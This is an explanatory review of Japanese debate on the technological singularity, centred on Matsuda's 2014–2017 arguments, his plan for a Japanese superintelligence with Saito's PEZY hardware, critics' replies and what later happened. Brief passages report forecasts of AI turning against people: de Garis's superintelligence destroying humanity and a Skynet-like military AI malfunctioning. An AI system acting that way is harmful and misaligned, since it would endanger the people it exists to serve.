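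Matsuda put his case to AI researchers in *2045年問題* (2014), a paper for the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. He argued that fossil fuels and minerals had made humanity rich, and he expected them to run short within decades. He dismissed a sustainable society based on renewable energy as a dream, because he saw human society, like the universe, as a dynamic system that cannot stand still. He concluded that by the end of the century industrial civilisation would either collapse into a new Stone Age or change fundamentally, with people becoming "transcendent" humans. He also allowed that humanity might die out.

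This is the weakest step in the paper. The parts of a system can change constantly while its total use of energy and materials stays roughly level, as in a mature forest. Matsuda may still be right that renewable energy will not be enough, but that depends on how much energy and material people can obtain and recycle, and he gave no figures.

Until 2029, Kurzweil's date for conscious AI, he expected the main advance towards the singularity to be intelligence amplification (IA), which combines people with computers to raise human ability. Books and web searches already do this to some extent, and he thought smart glasses would make it easier by putting information in front of the eyes. He expected a team to beat either a person or a computer alone, because computers were far better at calculation and memory while people were better at pattern recognition and intuition. His example was chess,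 where human-computer teams reportedly beat both the best players and the best programs. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, so a team's advantage may last only while the machine has weaknesses that a person can cover. Tsukamoto favoured the same approach in *人工知能の近未来* (2015), a collection of expert views from the Japanese policy institute NIRA, where he called for wearable devices to strengthen human intelligence.

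Matsuda used "strong" AI to mean AI with consciousness and treated the term as another name for AGI. The two are different, because a machine could do nearly any intellectual task without being conscious. Matsuda acknowledged that the philosopher John Searle, who introduced the terms "strong" and "weak" AI, doubted that a computer could be conscious at all. Much of the paper does not depend on consciousness, however, since a machine that can do office work threatens office jobs whether or not it is conscious.

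### Who educates an AI

Matsuda expected a strong AI to begin like a baby and learn through education, as HAL 9000 did in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He suggested giving it a robot body, or a virtual one in a simulated world, so that it could learn from experience.

Matsuda argued that because facts are objective, an AI's factual knowledge should be the same whoever builds it. But he saw no absolute standard for what is beautiful, pleasing or right, and thought an AI would take its values from its educators, as children form theirs in conversation with their parents. He wrote that Western educators would produce an AI with Christian values, and Chinese educators one that put China at the centre of the world. He thought either would disadvantage Japan, so the country might need its own strong AI with a "Japanese spirit" (大和魂, *Yamato-damashii*).

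The first half of this argument is more convincing than the second. If an AI learns its values from people, the choice of those people clearly matters. But Matsuda also wrote that values differ between individuals, which makes it hard to say what a Japanese AI would value. Its developers would have to choose among the values of many Japanese people, and other Japanese people might object to the result. Matsuda made the proposal tentatively in 2014, using "may" (かもしれない), but it became a starting point for his later campaign.

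### Losing jobs faster than people can retrain

Matsuda considered technological unemployment, the loss of jobs to machines, the most pressing effect of AI. He described two earlier waves, in which the Industrial Revolution put weavers and farm workers out of work and industrial robots displaced factory workers from the 1980s. He expected a third wave from AI and new kinds of robots. Self-driving cars could replace lorry and taxi drivers, and this time ordinary office workers would lose their jobs too. He cited a forecast that half of existing jobs would disappear by the 2030s, without adopting it as his own.

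Matsuda considered two reasons for optimism. The first is that both earlier waves also created many new jobs. He accepted this, but expected the third wave to come so quickly that people who lost their jobs could not easily learn the skills for new ones. The second is that robots make goods cheaper, so people might eventually live well without working. He compared this to the utopia communists once dreamed of, but answered that under present-day capitalism a small number of people take most of the new wealth, and that changing the social system would be extremely difficult.

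His case therefore depends on separate claims about the speed of change and the distribution of wealth. Slower progress would give workers time to retrain but would not by itself stop the gap between rich and poor from growing.

Matsuda mostly reported other people's forecasts for the period after 2045. Kurzweil expects some people to copy their minds into computers and become immortal. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicts machines a trillion trillion times as intelligent as a human, which would destroy humanity and might create new universes. As a cosmologist, Matsuda added that creating a universe is possible in principle, given enough energy, since some theories hold that ours began as a vacuum fluctuation. He also returned to military robots, arguing that the US military was in effect building Skynet, the hostile computer network in *The Terminator*, and that nobody could guarantee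 it would never malfunction.

### The debate of January 2015

Tsukamoto wanted the special issue to start a wider debate in Japan. He wrote that many scholars around the world supported Kurzweil's forecast and many opposed it, but that few people in Japan knew of it and the country spent almost nothing on research into it. He also stressed that intelligent machines would advance science and technology themselves, a step people often miss, and that progress would therefore speed up suddenly.

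Matsuda's survey *Wonder and Horror of Coming Technological Singularity and Superintelligence* covers types of superintelligence, existing projects, dangers and political consequences, and gives his own view on the politics. He defined the singularity as the point at which AI surpasses the intellectual ability of all humans combined. By Kurzweil's figures, this threshold is 10¹⁰ times higher than matching one person, a gap of 33 doublings that would take between 33 and 66 years under Moore's law.

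The most direct dissent came from Yukio-Pegio Gunji of Waseda University, who had been a professor of science at Kobe when Matsuda was there. In *Singularity: Nothing Changes*, he argued that machines can "beat" or "replace" people only if there is a single scale for comparing them. Two people who eat the same grilled fish have different experiences, and neither is better. Gunji would still want to eat his own fish even if a computer could taste it. For the same reason, he rejected the idea that a person could live forever as a copy in a computer.

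This is a good reply to the fear that human life will lose its meaning, but a poor one to Matsuda's worry about jobs. An employer does have a single scale, the cost of getting the work done, and can replace a worker without replacing the worker's experience of life. Gunji accepted that intelligent machines would intrude on human society, but he thought people could live with this because living things always have to deal with what comes from outside them.

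Tokuda's main doubt, which bears more directly on Matsuda's forecast, was that laws and institutions change much more slowly than technology. Kurzweil had told him that change would not slow down, and had written "Accelerating" on a card for him after the interview. But in Japan, a walking robot could use a public road only if its makers fitted it with brake lights and indicators, so that it counted as a vehicle. Self-driving cars still needed rules on licences, insurance and software certification. If such obstacles delayed machines that already worked, drivers would have more time to retrain than Matsuda feared. Office workers would benefit less, because road rules don't apply to software that does their work.

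## The Singularity Salon and the plan for a Japanese superintelligence

In 2015 Matsuda went from explaining the singularity to trying to make it happen in Japan. He started the Singularity Salon that year because the 2045 problem alarmed him. According to Univ Journal, he had little money for it but hoped to start a technological revolution by bringing together the country's "petit geniuses" and pooling their ideas.

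The Salon held public lectures, roughly one a month at first. WirelessWire News covered the eleventh in December 2015 and the fifteenth in April 2016. Satoshi Kurihara of the University of Electro-Communications spoke about AI that could converse with people using the kind of unspoken understanding that close acquaintances share. Koichi Takahashi of the research institute RIKEN covered computing, robotics and biology in a talk titled "What it takes to reinvent humanity". Tatsuya Mima of Ritsumeikan University discussed how far doctors should go in enhancing healthy brains, a question that matters for intelligence amplification. Another early speaker was Motoaki Saito, a former radiologist who headed the supercomputer company PEZY Computing and soon became central to Matsuda's plans.

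The Salon also inspired a much bigger event, the "Tokyo Singularity Summit", which the magazine WIRED Japan held on 29 September 2015 with the economy ministry as co-host. Over 600 people came, a record for a WIRED Japan event, according to *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), a two-part report in Dentsu-ho, the advertising company Dentsu's magazine. Matsuda told the audience that Japan was certain to lose if nothing changed. He said that Saito would build the hardware, and that he himself wanted young people to write the software.

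### The CODE BLUE keynote

Matsuda made the full case a month later in his keynote at CODE BLUE. He began with the Industrial Revolution, which divided the world into countries that industrialised and countries that fell behind. He expected superintelligence to divide it again, and feared that Japan would become a developing country.

Japan industrialised about a century after Britain and still became one of the world's richest countries. Matsuda therefore needed to explain why a country that started late could not catch up this time.

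The economist Tomohiro Inoue of Komazawa University later supplied one, on a panel with Matsuda that Dentsu published as *What is the world's new common sense, "Singularity"?* (2017). In today's economy, he said, growth in every country eventually settles at around 2% a year. In an economy where machines do nearly all the work, growth itself speeds up every year. The simplest textbook model of such an economy shows why. Output depends only on the stock of machines, so the growth rate is

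g = sA − δ

where s is the share of output that a country invests, A is the yearly output per unit of machinery, and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. With s = 25%, A = 0.3 and δ = 5%, the economy grows by 2.5% a year. If technology raises A by 2% a year, A doubles in 35 years and growth reaches 10%. Inoue called the resulting gap between countries the "Second Great Divergence". A country on the wrong side could still try to copy the technology, so the danger is greatest if the leaders can keep it to themselves.

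Matsuda also argued that nobody could stop AI, because armed forces and companies had strong motives to develop it. This is a good argument against one country stopping alone, but it is weaker against several stopping together. Masakazu Kobayashi of the KDDI Research Institute shared some of his pessimism about weapons, saying in the NIRA collection that the UN was trying to draft a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, but that it had no real binding force.

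If competition is what makes AI so hard to stop, Matsuda's own plan for a Japanese project would add to that competition. He had already warned that nobody could guarantee a military AI would never malfunction.

His last point was about research spending, which at the summit he put at 100:10:1 for the US, Europe and Japan. In Univ Journal he put the ratio for large American companies, Western governments and Japan at 1000:100:1. He calculated that even with the bigger budget the education ministry had requested, the American companies would still be outspending Japan 100 to 1.

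### Ten to thirty people for fifteen years

Since Japan could not match this spending, Matsuda proposed to bet on a few exceptional people. He wanted to pay 10 to 30 of them 30 million yen a year each (about $250,000 at the time) for 15 years:

10 people × 30 million yen × 15 years = 4.5 billion yen

30 people × 30 million yen × 15 years = 13.5 billion yen

Matsuda expected little from the government, bureaucrats or large companies. In Univ Journal he compared them to the shoguns and feudal lords of the 1850s and 1860s, who were of little use once American "black ships" had forced Japan to open up. He thought an economic crisis would be the next black ship, and that young people would take the lead as they had then.

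A small team is a reasonable bet if the main obstacle is a missing idea rather than a lack of money. But the sum covers only salaries, not computers, electricity or support staff. By Matsuda's figure, Google spent 50 billion yen, 4 to 11 times the cost of the whole plan, to get Demis Hassabis, the founder of the AI company DeepMind.

The timetable was also tight. Matsuda told CODE BLUE that a singularity could come from Japan in the 2020s, much earlier than 2045. A 15-year project that began in 2016 would have ended in 2030, so it would have needed to succeed on schedule or early, which is rare for research that depends on an undiscovered idea.

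### Software modelled on the neocortex

Matsuda was looking for what he called the "master algorithm" of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that handles perception, language and planning. The neocortex has a similar layered structure almost everywhere, whether the area deals with sight, hearing or touch. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all these areas carry out the same basic procedure on different inputs. If so, researchers could find that procedure, run it on a computer, and let it learn thousands of skills from experience, instead of having to program each one separately.

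Yuji Ichisugi of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) had a specific proposal. As Dentsu-ho reported from the summit, he described the cortex as a network of only about 50 areas, and the brain as a rather ordinary information-processing device. His algorithm, BESOM, treats the cortex as a huge Bayesian network, in which each variable depends directly on only a few others, its "parents":

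P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Such a network can reason from effects back to causes. Suppose 10% of pictures show a cat, and whiskers are visible in 80% of the cat pictures and 2% of the others. Once the network detects whiskers, the probability of a cat rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 82%

The higher probability of a cat then makes a tail more likely too, even if the tail is hidden. In perception, the cortex plausibly works in both directions like this, inferring an object from some details and then further details from the object.

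Ichisugi saw two obstacles: nobody had worked out the brain's algorithms, and running them would take too much computing power. Saito's hardware could help only with the computing power.

Hiroshi Yamakawa, who headed the AI laboratory of the internet company Dwango, took a more modular approach. His Whole Brain Architecture Initiative planned to build a machine-learning module for each of several brain regions and connect them according to the brain's overall layout. Different teams could then work on different parts. Yamakawa wanted an open community to do this because he thought AI experts alone could not foresee all the effects on society. This openness fits badly with Matsuda's hope of national advantage, since other countries could use an openly developed algorithm as easily as Japan could.

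### Saito's brain-scale computer

Matsuda had some reason to trust Saito. PEZY had built a supercomputer in seven months and another in four, and its machines took the top three places in the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by calculations per watt. At the summit, Saito said he could build an exascale computer by 2020 if he had enough money. Such a machine does 10¹⁸ calculations per second, 100 times as many as Japan's K computer.

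His long-term forecast was much less solid. He said that performance had risen a trillionfold from the first microprocessor in 1971 to 2011, and would reach 1,126 trillion times the 1971 level by 2021. These numbers are almost exactly 2⁴⁰ and 2⁵⁰, so they seem to come from assuming that performance doubles every year rather than from measurements.

The brain-scale machine was a separate project. According to Univ Journal, the cerebrum has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. Saito wanted to match these with 100 billion simple processor cores and 100 trillion links, an average of 1,000 per core. He believed it could all fit into 800 cubic centimetres.

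That leaves a cube about 0.02 millimetres wide for each core and its share of the wiring. Flat chips fall far short of this density, so Saito planned to stack them. Manufacturers would grind the silicon extremely thin to fit more layers into the same height. Tiny coils on neighbouring chips would exchange signals through a changing magnetic field, a technique from Tadahiro Kuroda's laboratory at Keio University that avoids running wires between the layers.

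Heat is an obvious problem. If each core used one millionth of a watt, the machine would give off 100 kilowatts in a space smaller than a milk carton. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. PEZY cooled its supercomputers by immersing them in liquid, but the liquid has to reach the hot parts, and a dense stack leaves little room for it.

Matsuda expected the finished machine to far outclass the brain, because electronic circuits are millions of times faster than neurons. But a brain's abilities depend on which neurons connect to which, how strongly, and how the connections change with experience, as well as on the number of parts. Without the master algorithm, the fast hardware would have had no program to run.

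### Could Japan compete?

Other Japanese experts were divided on Japan's chances, and most of them had more modest goals than superintelligence. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo was the most optimistic. In the NIRA collection he pointed out that Japan's AI society had about 3,000 members, against about 5,000 for its international counterpart, and that algorithms put Japanese speakers at no disadvantage. He thought Japan could catch up in about two years by training engineers in deep learning, the method of training neural networks with many layers. He wanted Japan to win an industrial contest, but he did not expect a singularity because he doubted that AI would ever design better AI by itself.

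At the summit, Matsuo said he thought Japan could win in "child AI", which recognises objects and learns to move, because it would be useful in factories, farming and construction. Young children do both easily, but both had long been hard for computers. He thought "adult AI", which finds patterns in large amounts of data, favoured companies like Google and Amazon that already had the data.

Kobayashi was closer to Matsuda on method. He said Japanese universities and companies had missed the start of deep learning in 2006 and were now rushing to set up institutes. He feared the institutes would waste public money if they were mainly for show, and thought it more important for individual researchers to develop broad knowledge and good judgement. Matsuda would probably have agreed, though he welcomed the new AI centre at AIST as one of Japan's few hopes.

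Noriko Arai of the National Institute of Informatics doubted the technology itself. She ran a project to see whether an AI could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam, and the AI had scored about as well as the average human candidate in mock exams. She compared deep learning to a standard statistical technique for summarising data, and did not think it could understand meaning or make better judgements than people.

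By 2017 Inoue was pessimistic about Japan for economic reasons. Many Japanese companies had been slow to adopt information technology, and the country's output of engineering papers was falling while America's and China's grew. He expected the profits from self-driving cars to go to whoever controlled the operating system, as they had to Microsoft with personal computers, rather than to the companies that assembled the hardware. This was also a problem for Matsuda's plan, because its most developed part was the hardware.

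### Brain capitalism and the ancient citizens

On the 2017 panel, Matsuda stressed that even "weak" AI, meaning AI without consciousness, would be enough to change the world. He had treated general AI and conscious AI as the same thing in his conference paper *The year 2045, when computers will surpass humankind* (2014), but he no longer did.

He also said that whichever country monopolised the master algorithm would dominate the world politically, economically and militarily, and that the company behind it would probably be worth more than 100 trillion yen. That was a cautious figure, since Apple was already worth about that much. He called the global contest to hire the few people capable of making the discovery "brain capitalism", and gave Google's purchase of DeepMind as an example.

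His hopes for ordinary people had become harder to reconcile with his fears. In Univ Journal he had described a good future in which machines do the work of slaves and everyone lives like a citizen of ancient Greece or Rome, with time for study, sport and hobbies. On the panel he drew on the historian Yuval Noah Harari to describe a much worse future, in which the rich merge with superintelligence and most other people become a class that nobody needs.

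The ancient citizens who lived at leisure owned the slaves, or at least shared in what the slaves produced. The good future therefore faces the problem of distribution that Matsuda had raised in 2014. Inoue thought the state would probably have to provide something like a basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

A brief search in Japanese found no dated statements by Matsuda from 2023 to 2026 on when AGI will arrive, on AI risk or on regulation. The latest source it found for his views was the 2017 panel.

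### What happened to the plan

Saito's part of the plan suffered the first setback on 5 December 2017, when Tokyo prosecutors arrested him and another PEZY official, Daisuke Suzuki. They suspected them of padding expenses to obtain 431 million yen in subsidies from a government agency (The Japan Times, 2017). In July 2018 the Tokyo District Court gave Suzuki a suspended three-year sentence for fraud involving about 653 million yen, and concluded that he had colluded with Saito. Saito was still on trial at that point (The Japan Times, 2018).

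By then, PEZY had helped to build Gyoukou, the world's fourth-fastest supercomputer, which ran at 19.4 petaflops, or 19.4 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second (Feldman, 2017, *President of PEZY Computing Arrested, Charged with Fraud*). Gyoukou was about twice as fast as the K computer, but an exascale machine would have to be about 50 times faster than Gyoukou. PEZY kept designing processors after the scandal, but it built neither the exascale computer nor the brain-scale one.

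Japan still had the world's fastest supercomputer from 2020 to 2022, RIKEN and Fujitsu's Fugaku, which ran at a little under half of exascale speed. The American machine Frontier passed the exascale mark in 2022. Having the fastest machine for two years did not make Japan a leader in AI, though Saito had said at the summit that a nation's power would eventually equal the capability of its supercomputers.

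The strongest public models now come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best models that anyone can download are Chinese. All of them use deep learning, mostly with versions of the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Developers first train the network to predict each word (or piece of a word) w in a text from the words before it, by reducing

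L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

L is large when the network gave the actual next word a low probability. The training program adjusts billions of connection strengths, little by little, to make L smaller over an enormous amount of text. Developers then train the model further by rewarding it for good answers and completed tasks.

None of this requires a map of the neocortex. Neural networks started as a rough imitation of the brain, but their success seems to come more from their scale than from their resemblance to it. June 2025 slides on the website of Japan's Ministry of Finance quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that he had meant to imitate the brain, but generative AI made him think the result might be better than the brain.

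Matsuda was right in a broader sense that one general learning method could produce many different skills, and he was right about the fight for talent. But his budget was far too small, and a team of 30 geniuses could not have competed without money for computing. At 2015 exchange rates, 13.5 billion yen was about $110 million, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training the 2023 model GPT-4 alone cost more than $100 million.

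The opportunity Matsuo saw for Japan has also been slow to materialize. He had advised the country to concentrate on getting real robots to move and handle things as people do. According to the ministry's slides, AI advances have nearly always come sooner than researchers forecast, but this area is one of the few exceptions. Arai's doubts about deep learning have held up less well, since today's models do far more than she thought the method could.

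At the summit, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel cited a median expert forecast of 2040 for AGI and 2060 for superintelligence, which made Matsuda's forecast of a singularity in the 2020s look extreme. By August 2026 Altman had said that the singularity had arrived. If Altman is right, Matsuda predicted the correct decade but the wrong country. Van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, asked two South African experts about the claim, and they agreed on how to test it but not on whether it was true.
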